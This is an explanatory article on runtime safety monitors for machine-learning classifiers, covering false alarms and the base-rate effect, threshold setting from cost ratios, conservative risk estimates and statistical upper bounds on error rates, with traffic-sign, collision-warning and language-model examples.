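# Conservative error estimates and false alarms in safety monitors for machine learning

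## What does a monitor on a classifier do, and how can it be wrong?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it may identify the type of traffic sign in a photograph, label a scan "tumour" or "no tumour", or label a chatbot's reply "harmful" or "harmless". Modern classifiers learn from labelled examples, and all of them make mistakes. A safety monitor is a second component that runs beside the classifier and raises an alarm when the rest of the system should not rely on the classifier's output. The system then uses a fallback, which may be to stop, ask a human, or switch to a simpler method. Designers often make monitors conservative, so that they deliberately err towards overstating the classifier's risk. As a result, the monitor will sometimes raise an alarm when the classifier is right.

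### From camera image to fallback

In a car that reads traffic signs, the camera delivers an image and the classifier, a neural network, names the sign. The monitor then computes a score for how doubtful that answer is and compares it with a fixed alarm threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the answer goes to the driving software. Otherwise, the monitor raises an alarm, the system discards the answer and the fallback begins. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) describes this arrangement for neural networks in general, with stopping at the side of the road and handing the image to a human as possible fallbacks. In a car with a driver, the fallback may be a disengagement, in which the automated function switches itself off and hands control to the driver.

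A monitor guards against classifier mistakes, which can be as simple as the example in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), where the camera records a speed limit sign and the classifier outputs "stop sign".

The easiest score to obtain is the classifier's own confidence, since most networks already assign each category a number between 0 and 1. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, warn against using that number as it stands, because a network can be wrong with high confidence. Other scores measure how unusual the image is compared with the training data, or how much several separately trained networks disagree. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a classifier can handle some unfamiliar images well and fail on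 familiar ones, so they would judge a monitor by how well it detects incorrect answers.

### One answer, or the error rate over a month

A monitor of this kind judges one output at a time. Engineers also want to know how often the classifier is wrong over an hour, a month or a thousand signs. People easily run these questions together, since "uncertainty" and "reliability" can refer to either. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the long-run error rate as a sum over all possible inputs:

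$$G = \sum_x \mathbf{1}[N(x) \neq f(x)] \cdot O(x)$$

Here $N(x)$ is the classifier's answer to input $x$, and $f(x)$ is the right answer. The bracketed term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $O(x)$ is the probability that $x$ occurs in use. The error rate depends on $O(x)$, so rare inputs contribute little to it, and the same classifier can have a different error rate in another country or season. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 calls this error rate the probability of failure on demand.

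In the traffic sign data of Groß and colleagues, the classifier's average error reveals little about a single case. They had the classifier vote over up to ten successive images of the same sign, which reduced its average error from 7.89% to 5.57%. For 65.9% of cases, their monitor could put the chance of error at 0.72% at most, with 99.9% confidence. The classifier must then have been wrong in roughly 15% of the remaining cases.

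Either quantity can trigger a fallback, but the time scales differ. If one reading is doubtful, the system may discard it and fall back, perhaps only until the next image arrives. A high error rate over the past week is a reason to switch the whole function off, or to confine it to daylight, even if no single reading looked doubtful. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues for monitoring robots for this kind of slow decline, because repeated replanning, rising uncertainty or more frequent interventions can mean that safety margins are shrinking even when no individual event counts as a failure.

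Nobody labels the signs that a car passes, so the system cannot count its errors, and an engineer has to infer the error rate. The result may be an error estimate, which is a best guess that is as likely to be too low as too high, or an error bound, which the true rate exceeds only with a small stated probability, given stated assumptions.

### Two errors, and a count of them

A monitor that judges single outputs can go wrong in two ways. It can raise a false alarm on an output that was safe to use, or it can miss an unsafe output. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that set off an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of unsafe outputs that do not. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines both rates this way for monitors on language models and matches them to type I and type II errors in statistics. Because the false-alarm rate is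 a share of safe outputs, not of alarms, a rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of alarms are false.

An answer can be wrong but still safe. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades confusions between signs by severity and puts some at level zero. A car that mistakes a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign is unlikely to do anything dangerous. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tests monitors on whether they stop hazardous misperceptions and ignore harmless ones, since over-cautious monitors cause frequent disengagements. For simplicity, the arithmetic below treats every wrong answer as unsafe and every right one as safe.

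Suppose the classifier reads 10,000 signs and gets 2% wrong. The monitor flags 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on | 9,310 | 20 (misses) | 9,330 |
| Withheld | 490 (false alarms) | 180 (catches) | 670 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, express the same four cells as probabilities. In their terms, the monitor turns content failures, where a wrong output arrives, into omission failures, where no output arrives. The error rate among answers that reach the driving software has dropped from 2% to about 0.2%. But the monitor has not corrected any answers, and the car now gets a correct reading for 93.1% of signs, down from 98%.

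Safety engineers generally welcome this exchange of wrong outputs for missing ones. The software that receives the outputs can't tell a wrong "stop" from a correct one, but it can detect a missing output in time to react, and the designers can decide beforehand how the car should respond.

The argument assumes that something useful can be done after an alarm. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated robot arms. They restarted each of 66 failed runs from points saved along the way and tried either carrying on or making a scripted recovery move. Only 34 of the runs had a point from which one of these responses had at least an even chance of success, by a deliberately cautious estimate. In the other 32, even a perfectly accurate alarm would have left little to do except start again. When carrying on was the only option, the number of runs with such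 a point fell from 34 to 14.

### Why most alarms are false

Of the 670 alarms in the table, 490 are false, or 73%. That may look like a broken monitor, but it follows from the numbers that went in. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so a small slice of the right ones outweighs nearly all of the wrong ones. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. With $p$ for the share of answers that are wrong, $D$ for the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) and $F$ for the false-alarm rate,

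$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

Suppose the classifier improves until it gets only 0.1% of signs wrong, while the monitor's two rates stay the same. (This is a simplification, because the remaining errors may be harder to detect.) Out of 10,000 signs, the classifier now gets 10 wrong, and the monitor catches 9 of them. The monitor also flags 5% of the 9,990 right answers, or about 500, so about 98% of its alarms are false. The driver gets about as many false alarms as before but very few true ones. For half of all alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, compared with 1.8% for the older classifier.

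Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits to a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel. Engineers have encountered the effect repeatedly. For example, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) observed in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings will be true, even from a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate.

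Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from real attacks. If an intrusion detector catches every attack and flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are true. If it flags one in 1,000, about 2% are. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the ability to recognise attacks, limits how useful such a detector can be. The same holds for any monitor on a classifier that seldom makes mistakes.

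Counting alarms is therefore also a poor way to estimate the error rate. In the first version of the example, the monitor flags 6.7% of signs while the classifier gets 2% wrong. After the improvement, the monitor flags 5.1% while the classifier gets 0.1% wrong, so the alarm rate is about fifty times the error rate.

### Moving the threshold, and finding a better score

A designer can cut false alarms at once by raising the threshold, and will then miss more errors. To see the size of the exchange, suppose that the scores of right answers follow a bell curve, that the scores of wrong answers follow another of the same width, and that their centres lie 2.93 standard deviations apart. These assumptions reproduce the monitor above, with its 5% false alarms and 90% detection. Other thresholds on the same score give the following for 10,000 signs with 200 errors:

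| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Misses | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 55 | 40% |
| 5% | 490 | 20 | 73% |
| 10% | 980 | 10 | 84% |
| 20% | 1,960 | 4 | 91% |

Each additional error caught brings more false alarms as the percentage rises. Going from 1% to 5% adds about 11 false alarms for each additional error caught, and going from 10% to 20% adds more than 150. Where to stop depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

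Weiss and Tonella measured this trade-off on photographs of European traffic signs, many of them of poor quality. Without a monitor, the classifier was right 81% of the time. With a threshold chosen to flag 1% of right answers, the system accepted 89% of the images and got 90% of those right. With a target of 10%, it accepted 75% and got 97% of those right. These figures imply that the share of wrong answers the monitor missed fell from just under half to about an eighth.

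A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's detection rate against its false-alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. Axelsson notes that every such curve runs from the point where both rates are 0, because the monitor never raises an alarm, to the point where both are 1, because it always does. A monitor that raised alarms at random would trace the straight diagonal between these points. The plot does not include the share of the classifier's answers that are wrong, so the monitor in the example has the same curve before and after the classifier improves. A designer who looks only at the curve will not learn that 98% of the alarms are now false.

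Changing the threshold moves the monitor along its curve. To reduce both false alarms and misses, the designer needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones better. If the two bell curves were 3.5 standard deviations apart, a false-alarm rate of 3% would give 294 false alarms and 11 misses, down from 490 and 20.

The choice of score can greatly affect how many errors a monitor detects. Schirmer and colleagues compared two scores on a small language model's solutions to mathematics problems. One came from a separate model that grades each step, and the other from the small model's own confidence in its words. At a false-alarm rate near 30%, monitors that used the grading model detected over 90% of wrong solutions, while those that used the small model's confidence detected about half. The better score also requires more computation, since a second model has to run alongside the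 first.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, found a similar gap for a program that detects people in photographs. Without a monitor, the program detected 64.3% of the people. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, three older scores, which flag unusual activity inside the detector, raised this only to about 65% among the images they accepted. A new score that learns directly from the detector's failures raised it to 84.5%. On sketches, however, the new score reached 29.5%, compared with 34.1% for the best of the older ones.

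Some monitors predict errors little better than chance. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a program that finds runways in synthetic landing images and gets about 20% of them wrong. One checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range for which the program was designed, another checks brightness and similar properties of the image, and the third checks values inside the network. Each caught between 20% and 23% of the errors. As shares of the images that the program handled correctly, their false-alarm rates work out at about 20%, 19% and 8%. Random alarms on a fifth of the images would also catch about a fifth of the errors, which is close to what the position check and the image check achieved in this test. However, the position check is meant to enforce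 operating limits, and the image check is meant for degraded images. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors and flagged 39% of the images that the program had handled correctly.

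## Why overstate a classifier's risk on purpose?

A short calculation sets the alarm threshold from the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm, and it works best with an accurate estimate of the risk. The reasons for overstating the risk come instead from limited test data, changing conditions, the way developers choose models, and the needs of people who build on the estimate.

### From two costs to a threshold

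Suppose that an output has probability $p$ of being unsafe. If the system uses the output, the expected cost is $p$ times the cost of a miss. If the monitor raises an alarm, the expected cost is $1-p$ times the cost of a false alarm. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should stop the system when the probability that an output is unsafe exceeds 1/11, or 9.1%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%, so the monitor should stop the system even when an output is 99.8% likely to be safe.

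Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, apply this rule to alarms that predict collisions between two vehicles. They suggest that one might treat an unnoticed collision as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and they test ratios of 1, 10 and 100. The ratios are illustrations and do not come from accident costs. To get nearly exact probabilities, they simulated 20,000 possible futures for each traffic situation. These are the results for a left turn across oncoming traffic, with collisions predicted up to one second ahead:

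| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Alarm threshold | Collisions missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 13.5% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 19.2% |

When the alarm had to predict collisions 2.5 seconds ahead, a ratio of 100 again left 1.8% of them undetected, but the false-alarm rate rose to 56.1%.

All the extra caution in the table comes from the threshold, since the probabilities are the same in each row. Unequal costs justify lowering the threshold, but not inflating the probabilities, which would have raised the expected cost that the alarm is meant to minimize. Suppose the true collision probability is 5% and a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm. Measured in false alarms, staying silent costs 0.5 on average and raising an alarm costs 0.95. A monitor that doubles its estimate to 10% crosses the 9.1% threshold, so it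 raises an alarm and incurs nearly twice the expected cost. Motro and colleagues also show that if an estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the extra expected cost is at most $\varepsilon\,(C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}})$, whether the estimate is too high or too low.

The rule assumes that a true alarm prevents all the harm. If the fallback prevents only half of it, an alarm is less useful, and at a ratio of 10 the threshold rises from 9.1% to 16.7%. The penalty for a false alarm also has to include any danger the fallback creates, such as a sudden stop on a motorway.

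The same rule can show how much worse than a needless intervention a miss must be to justify a given threshold. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor for AI agents and automated vehicles that estimates the probability of remaining safe. With its threshold at 0.7, it intervenes when that probability drops below 70%. If the estimates are accurate, this threshold is right for someone who considers a miss 2.3 times as bad as a needless intervention. *ProbGuard* tuned the threshold by looking at false alarms on safe runs, and did not choose this ratio directly. The traffic sign monitor described earlier, with its 5% false-alarm rate, implies a ratio of about 29.

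### Why a best guess may be too low

The calculation needs $p$, but the designer has only an estimate of it. When Motro and colleagues simulated 10 futures per situation instead of 20,000, the expected cost barely changed at a ratio of 1 but rose from 0.255 to 0.642 at a ratio of 100. Suppose the true collision probability is 5% and the alarm threshold is 1%. About 60% of the time, ten simulated futures will contain no collision, so the monitor will estimate the risk as zero and raise no alarm. A false alarm because one future in ten happened to end in a crash does much less harm. Random errors in the estimate therefore do most harm when they make it too low, which is a reason to push a noisy estimate upwards.

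*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of monitor that learn from limited data. Both learn how a system moves from state to state and then predict the risk of a collision from sensor readings. One uses a single estimate for the probability of each move. The other uses an interval for each probability and reports the highest risk that the intervals allow. In a typical test, where one robot watches another, the single-estimate monitor understated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, which is about what one would expect from best guesses. The interval monitor almost never understated it, and in most tests its false-alarm rate stayed close to that of an ideal monitor.

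Most of the understatements were small. To show that they can be large, the researchers built a test system with regions that it rarely enters. The monitor with single estimates had few samples from those regions and rated some very dangerous sequences as low-risk. The monitor with intervals overstated the risk because its intervals there were wide.

More data from the same source will not help if conditions change. Suppose a classifier misreads 1% of signs by day and 6% at night, and 80% of the test images show daylight. The measured error rate is 2%. For a car that drives half its distance at night, the true rate is 3.5%. Distribution shift can also lower the error rate, but developers tune their models to the data they have, so a shift is more likely to raise it. The system cannot always use a separate error rate for each condition either, because, as *CUBICS* (2026) points out, it may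 be unsure whether it is in rain or darkness.

An allowance for small samples does not cover ignorance of relevant variables. Skurka and colleagues hid some relevant variables from their learning program, which voids the mathematical guarantee. In one such test, based on the game of snakes and ladders, even the monitor that used intervals understated the risk for a significant number of sequences.

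Choosing the best of several models by their test results also biases the error estimate downward. If ten classifiers all have a true error rate of 2% and each is tested on its own 1,000 images, they will make 20 errors on average, but the best of the ten will typically make 13 or 14. A developer who honestly reports the best one's test result will claim an error rate of about 1.35%, which is a third too low. If there are enough images, the developer can easily correct this by testing the chosen classifier again on new ones.

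The remaining reason to overstate the risk is that people who use the figure in a safety case need to be confident that it isn't too low. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use, and it usually combines claims from several teams. According to *CUBICS*, monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint, and don't give a failure probability with a quantified confidence that the rest of the argument could use. If a safety case needs ten independent figures, none of them too low, and each is a best guess with an even chance of being too low, the chance that all ten hold is 1 in 1,024. With ten error bounds that each hold with 99.5% confidence, the chance is at least 95%.

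### What "conservative" means formally

Researchers have given the word several definitions, and some of them do not require any overstatement. Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, consider a monitor that reports a probability $\hat{p}$ that the system will stay safe for a certain time. They call the monitor calibrated if

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

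and conservative if

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \hat{p} = p) \geq p \quad \text{for every } p$$

At least 95% of the moments when a conservative monitor reports a 95% chance of safety must turn out safe. A perfectly calibrated monitor meets this requirement exactly. A monitor that always reports zero also meets it, so the definition is of little use without a separate measure of how well the monitor tells safe moments from unsafe ones.

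Skurka and colleagues set a stricter standard. They compare the monitor with an ideal one, which makes the best possible estimate of the risk from the available observations. A monitor is "cautious" if its risk estimate is at least as high as the ideal monitor's for every sequence of observations. Suppose that half of all images carry a risk of 1% and half a risk of 5%, and that the ideal monitor can tell them apart. A monitor that reports 3% for every image is right on average, so it is conservative under the 2023 definition. It is not cautious, because it understates the risk for the higher-risk images, for which a cautious monitor has to report at least 5%.

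A third version allows for small violations. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) define the conservative calibration error as the largest amount, across all levels of confidence, by which the reported probability of safety exceeds the observed frequency. A monitor is conservative if this error is zero or negative. An error of 0.1 means that, at some level of confidence, the reported probability was 10 percentage points too high.

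### When several estimates feed into one

A car's overall risk depends on its camera, its classifier and its brakes, and a conservative risk estimate for each does not guarantee a conservative estimate for the whole car. Cleaveland and colleagues proved in 2023 that the overall estimate is also conservative if three assumptions hold. The model of the system must never overstate safety for any state. The component that estimates the current state must be calibrated. Once the true state is known, the monitor's output must give no further information about whether the system will stay safe. In a simulation of two water tanks, which ran dry or overflowed in 74 of 500 runs, their monitor was close to calibrated. However, they could not prove the first assumption because they had fitted the model of the sensors to average behaviour.

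Ruchkin and colleagues study a system that is safe if two conditions both hold, each with its own monitor. The obvious way to combine the two reports is to multiply them. Suppose each monitor's calibration error is at most $e_1$ or $e_2$. If the conditions are independent given the combined report, and each monitor's report already contains everything that the combined report reveals about its condition, then a combined report of $x$ guarantees a true probability of at least

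$$\max(0,\, x - e_1) \cdot \max(0,\, x - e_2)$$

A product of two probabilities is never larger than either factor, so when the combined report is $x$, each condition holds with probability at least about $x$. With errors of up to 5 points, a combined report of 90% guarantees only a 72% chance that both conditions hold, and a report of 30% guarantees only 6%. Even with two perfectly calibrated monitors, a report of 90% guarantees only 81%. Averaging the reports is worse, and the researchers show that no general guarantee exists for averages. For example, reports of 100% and 20% average to 60%, although the chance that both conditions hold cannot exceed 20%.

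They also tried making the individual monitors more cautious by penalising overconfidence more heavily, but this does not reliably make the monitors' product conservative. It worked for a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, where the product's conservative calibration error fell from 0.18 to −0.08, though its average calibration error rose from 0.11 to 0.31. For a simulated car climbing a hill, the conservative calibration error barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.176. One of the two monitors had become more cautious on average but less cautious in its most confident reports.

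Independence matters most where a design relies on redundancy. If a car needs only one of two sensors to work and each fails 1% of the time, multiplying the two rates gives a 0.01% chance that both fail. Fog that blinds both sensors could raise the true figure to nearly 1%, about a hundred times higher. Adding is safer than multiplying because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even if they are not independent.

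In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) divide the distance between a car and an obstacle into bins and compute an interval for the detection rate in each. To be 95% confident that 40 intervals are all correct, they would need 99.875% confidence in each one. They then widen every interval further because the detection rate also varies within a bin. They estimate how much it varies from a smooth curve fitted to all the data, and their proof that the result is conservative for the whole car depends on the curve not understating this variation.

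In a driving simulator, an emergency braking system crashed in 330 of 500 runs. A model that used single estimates instead of intervals never produced a range that contained the true probability of safety, at any bin size. With intervals but no widening, the range contained the true probability only when the bins were small, while the full method's range contained it at every bin size.

### Counting caution twice

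A designer who has both an inflated estimate and a low threshold may be paying for the same caution twice. Suppose the agreed cost ratio is 10 to 1 and the monitor doubles every risk estimate. It will raise an alarm whenever the true risk exceeds 1/22, which is the correct threshold for a ratio of 21 to 1. Nobody chose that ratio. In general, multiplying the estimates by $k$ turns a ratio of $r$ into

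$$k(r+1) - 1$$

The traffic sign example gives an idea of the damage. The table uses the same 10,000 signs, 200 errors and bell curves as before, and measures total cost in false alarms, with each miss counted as 10:

| Risk estimate | Effective cost ratio | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10 | 220 | 36 | 580 |
| Doubled | 21 | 390 | 24 | 630 |
| Multiplied by 32 | 351 | 2,100 | 3 | 2,130 |

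Doubling the estimates prevents 12 misses but adds 170 false alarms, or about 14 for each miss prevented. The designer had said that a miss was as bad as 10 false alarms, so doubling increases the total loss modestly, which many designers would accept. Multiplying the estimates by 32 nearly quadruples the total loss.

*The Perils of Prudence* (1986), a critique by the Harvard policy scholars Nichols and Zeckhauser of how American agencies assessed cancer risks, shows how cautious assumptions compound. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the analyst sets each at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times too high, even though each choice looks prudent on its own. For one dry-cleaning fluid, analysts who considered two possible values for each of three factors got risk estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000. The officials who decided on regulations rarely saw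 the range or the most likely value, only the upper bound. Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it should be separate jobs, because otherwise analysts make policy choices without anyone noticing.

Nichols and Zeckhauser also object that conservative estimates inflate some risks more than others. Suppose a classifier has read a rare sign correctly in all 20 of its tests, and has misread a common sign in 8% of 10,000 tests. A 95% upper bound puts the error rate at about 14% for the rare sign and 8.5% for the common one. With a threshold of 9.1%, the monitor rejects every reading of the rare sign and accepts the common one, even if the rare sign is the safer of the two. If a human has to check each alarm, the needless checks also take time away from the useful ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that such distortions can leave total risk higher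 than realistic estimates would. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) goes further, arguing that strong precaution gives no guidance because every course of action, including inaction, creates some risk.

Defenders of inflated estimates can answer that the cost ratio accounts for how bad a miss would be, while the error bound accounts for uncertainty about the error rate. If a classifier reads the rare sign correctly 20 times out of 20, its observed error rate is zero, but no sensible designer would put zero into the cost rule.

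Ignorance of the true error rate is a reason to replace the raw test result with a better average, but it does not by itself justify using the bound. The expected loss from using an output rises in proportion to $p$, so for a single decision the designer needs only the average of the plausible error rates, weighted by how likely each is. If every error rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, the average after 20 correct readings is 1/22, or 4.5%. This is well above the raw result of zero, but the 9.1% threshold lies between it and the 14% bound, so the average and the bound lead to different decisions.

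The rest of the margin needs another justification, and sometimes there is one. One wrong error rate can affect every car in a fleet on the same snowy day, and an operator may fear a hundred simultaneous failures more than a hundred scattered ones. The cost rule leaves this out because it adds up costs one output at a time. A supplier may also not know how its customers will use a classifier, or what a miss would cost them, and then a bound is the only figure they can all safely rely on. Correcting for a known bias is different because it counts nothing twice and makes the estimate more accurate, as when a winner's test score is raised from 1.35% back to 2%.

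The objection is strongest when one team controls both the estimate and the threshold and has already agreed on a cost ratio. That team should use its best estimate in the rule and keep the bound for the safety case. The objection is also strong when several stages each add their own margin. The 2025 method of Cleaveland and colleagues is a mild example. It lets users scale how much the intervals are widened to suit their attitude to risk, which puts a policy choice inside the estimate. In one simulated test, 70% of the full widening was enough.

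Some designs can avoid accumulating margins by adding a single margin at the end. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) compares two monitors that predict from camera images whether a requirement will hold over a stretch of time. One adds a margin to each predicted value and then combines the values, so the total margin grows with the length of the stretch. The other predicts the combined result directly and adds one margin, which hardly grows as the stretch gets longer. However, the combined result is harder to predict.

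## How is an upper bound on the error rate computed from test data?

To compute an upper bound on the error rate, an engineer runs the classifier on labelled test cases, counts the errors, and finds the highest true error rate that could plausibly produce so few. The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the classifier will receive in use. If conditions change after the test, the bound needs a correction.

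### A test without errors

Suppose a classifier reads 300 signs and gets all of them right. If its true error rate is $p$ and the readings are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean test is $(1-p)^{300}$. This is 22% for an error rate of 0.5%, 4.9% for a rate of 1%, and 0.2% for a rate of 2%. The 95% error bound is the rate at which a clean test has a probability of exactly 5%. For $n$ tests,

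$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 clean tests, the exact bound is 0.994% and the shortcut gives 1%, so the shortcut is slightly conservative. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3. *Sample Compression Unleashed*, a 2024 paper on machine learning theory, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a guide to small clinical trials, derive the same formula for the case of no observed events. In drug safety it is called the "rule of 3", and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

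The number of clean tests grows in inverse proportion to the error rate that the engineer wants to demonstrate:

| Error rate to demonstrate | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

The third row corresponds to the real target for a hardwired backup protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The system had to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) puts the number of tests needed for 99% confidence in that target at between 10,000 and 100,000. The main protection system, which relied on software, had a target of no more than one failure in 1,000 demands.

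Each error increases the number of tests needed. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%, the engineer needs about 470 tests if one fails and about 630 if two fail. The engineer also has to fix the number of tests in advance. Suppose the engineer plans to run 300 tests and accept the classifier if none fail, but to run 173 more if exactly one fails and accept it if all of those pass. A classifier with a true error rate of 1% would then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets a second chance to pass.

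### Five errors in a thousand tests

Now suppose the classifier makes 5 errors in 1,000 tests. The error estimate is 0.5%. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, extends the reasoning for clean tests. It is the error rate at which a result this good or better has a probability of 5%. With $k$ errors in $n$ tests, it is the $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

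For 5 errors in 1,000 test examples, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.05%. A classifier with that error rate would make 10 or 11 errors on average, and would make 5 or fewer about one time in twenty.

*Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) recounts a theorem from John Langford's 2005 tutorial that states this bound for classifiers. The theorem holds for any classifier and any distribution of inputs, but only if the developer has not used the test cases to build or choose the classifier. A developer who tests ten classifiers and keeps the best can still get a valid bound by computing each of the ten at 99.5% confidence, as with the ten figures in a safety case. If the chosen classifier made 5 errors in 1,000, its bound rises from 1.05% to about 1.4%.

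Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula. With $\hat{p}$ for the observed error rate and $\delta$ for the accepted chance that the bound is too low, the bound is

$$\hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence, this adds 3.9 percentage points to the observed 0.5%, so the bound is about 4.4%, four times the exact one. If the true rate were 4.4%, the chance of seeing 5 or fewer errors in 1,000 tests would be less than one in a trillion, although the engineer had asked only for a chance below one in twenty.

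The formula is so loose because its margin depends on the number of tests but not on the number of errors, and must therefore be wide enough for any true error rate. Measured error rates vary most from one set of tests to another when the true rate is 50%. With 1,000 tests per set, their standard deviation is then 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for a true rate of 0.5%. Hoeffding's margin is wide enough for a true rate of 50%, but a good classifier's error rate is far lower.

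The gap widens for rarer errors. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes tests of whether a system ever gives ridiculous answers, compares Hoeffding's formula with the Chernoff bound, which accounts for the observed error rate. For 5 errors in 1,000 tests, the Chernoff bound is 1.26%. With the Chernoff bound, fewer than 10,000 samples were enough to show that less than 0.052% of answers were ridiculous. Hoeffding's margin shrinks to 0.052% only after about 5.5 million samples.

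An engineer who is counting errors has no statistical reason to use Hoeffding's formula. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the exact interval always lies inside Hoeffding's, and *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) states the same for one-sided bounds. Unlike the exact interval, Hoeffding's formula also works for any quantity between fixed limits, such as a severity score from 0 to 1, but it may not be the best choice there either. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) compared it with an exact bound on how often such a score passes a threshold, and the exact bound was tighter on average in every configuration tested.

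### What 95% confidence means

A 95% upper bound of 1% means that if the classifier's error rate were above 1%, it would classify all 300 test signs correctly at most 5% of the time. The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many tests. It is not the probability that this classifier's error rate is below 1%, which also depends on how common good classifiers are.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 classifiers for testing, of which 900 have an error rate of 1.2% and 100 have a rate of 0.1%. Each classifier is tested on 300 signs. About 24 of the worse classifiers and 74 of the better ones will make no errors, and all 98 will receive a bound of 1%, which is too low for the 24. The method's guarantee still holds over all 1,000 classifiers, since only 2.4% of the bounds are too low. Among the 98 that made no errors, however, about a quarter have an error rate above their bound. This share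 would be much smaller if most of the submitted classifiers had the 0.1% error rate.

The confidence level also doesn't account for the chance that the calculation's assumptions are wrong. If the labels are wrong, or the tests are all of the same easy kind, a 95% bound can be too low far more than 5% of the time.

### Using the scores as well as the errors

Counting errors discards information, because a case that the classifier barely got right counts the same as one it got right easily. *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) describes a method meant to use this information. It applies to classifiers that compute a score and choose between two categories according to whether the score is above or below zero. If the scores for one category follow a bell curve, their mean and standard deviation determine how often a score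 will fall on the wrong side of zero. Both are estimated from a limited test, so the method replaces them with cautious limits and adds the chance that those limits are wrong. The result is a single figure that an engineer can use in a wider safety calculation.

They tried this on a program that classifies breast tissue samples as benign or malignant. The published rates work out to 1 error among 120 malignant samples, or 0.8%. The fitted bell curve gave 1.6%, and the cautious version gave 6.4%. Likewise adding the remaining 1% to the exact 99% binomial bound of 5.4% gives practically the same result. So in this test, the extra assumption of a bell curve did not lower the bound.

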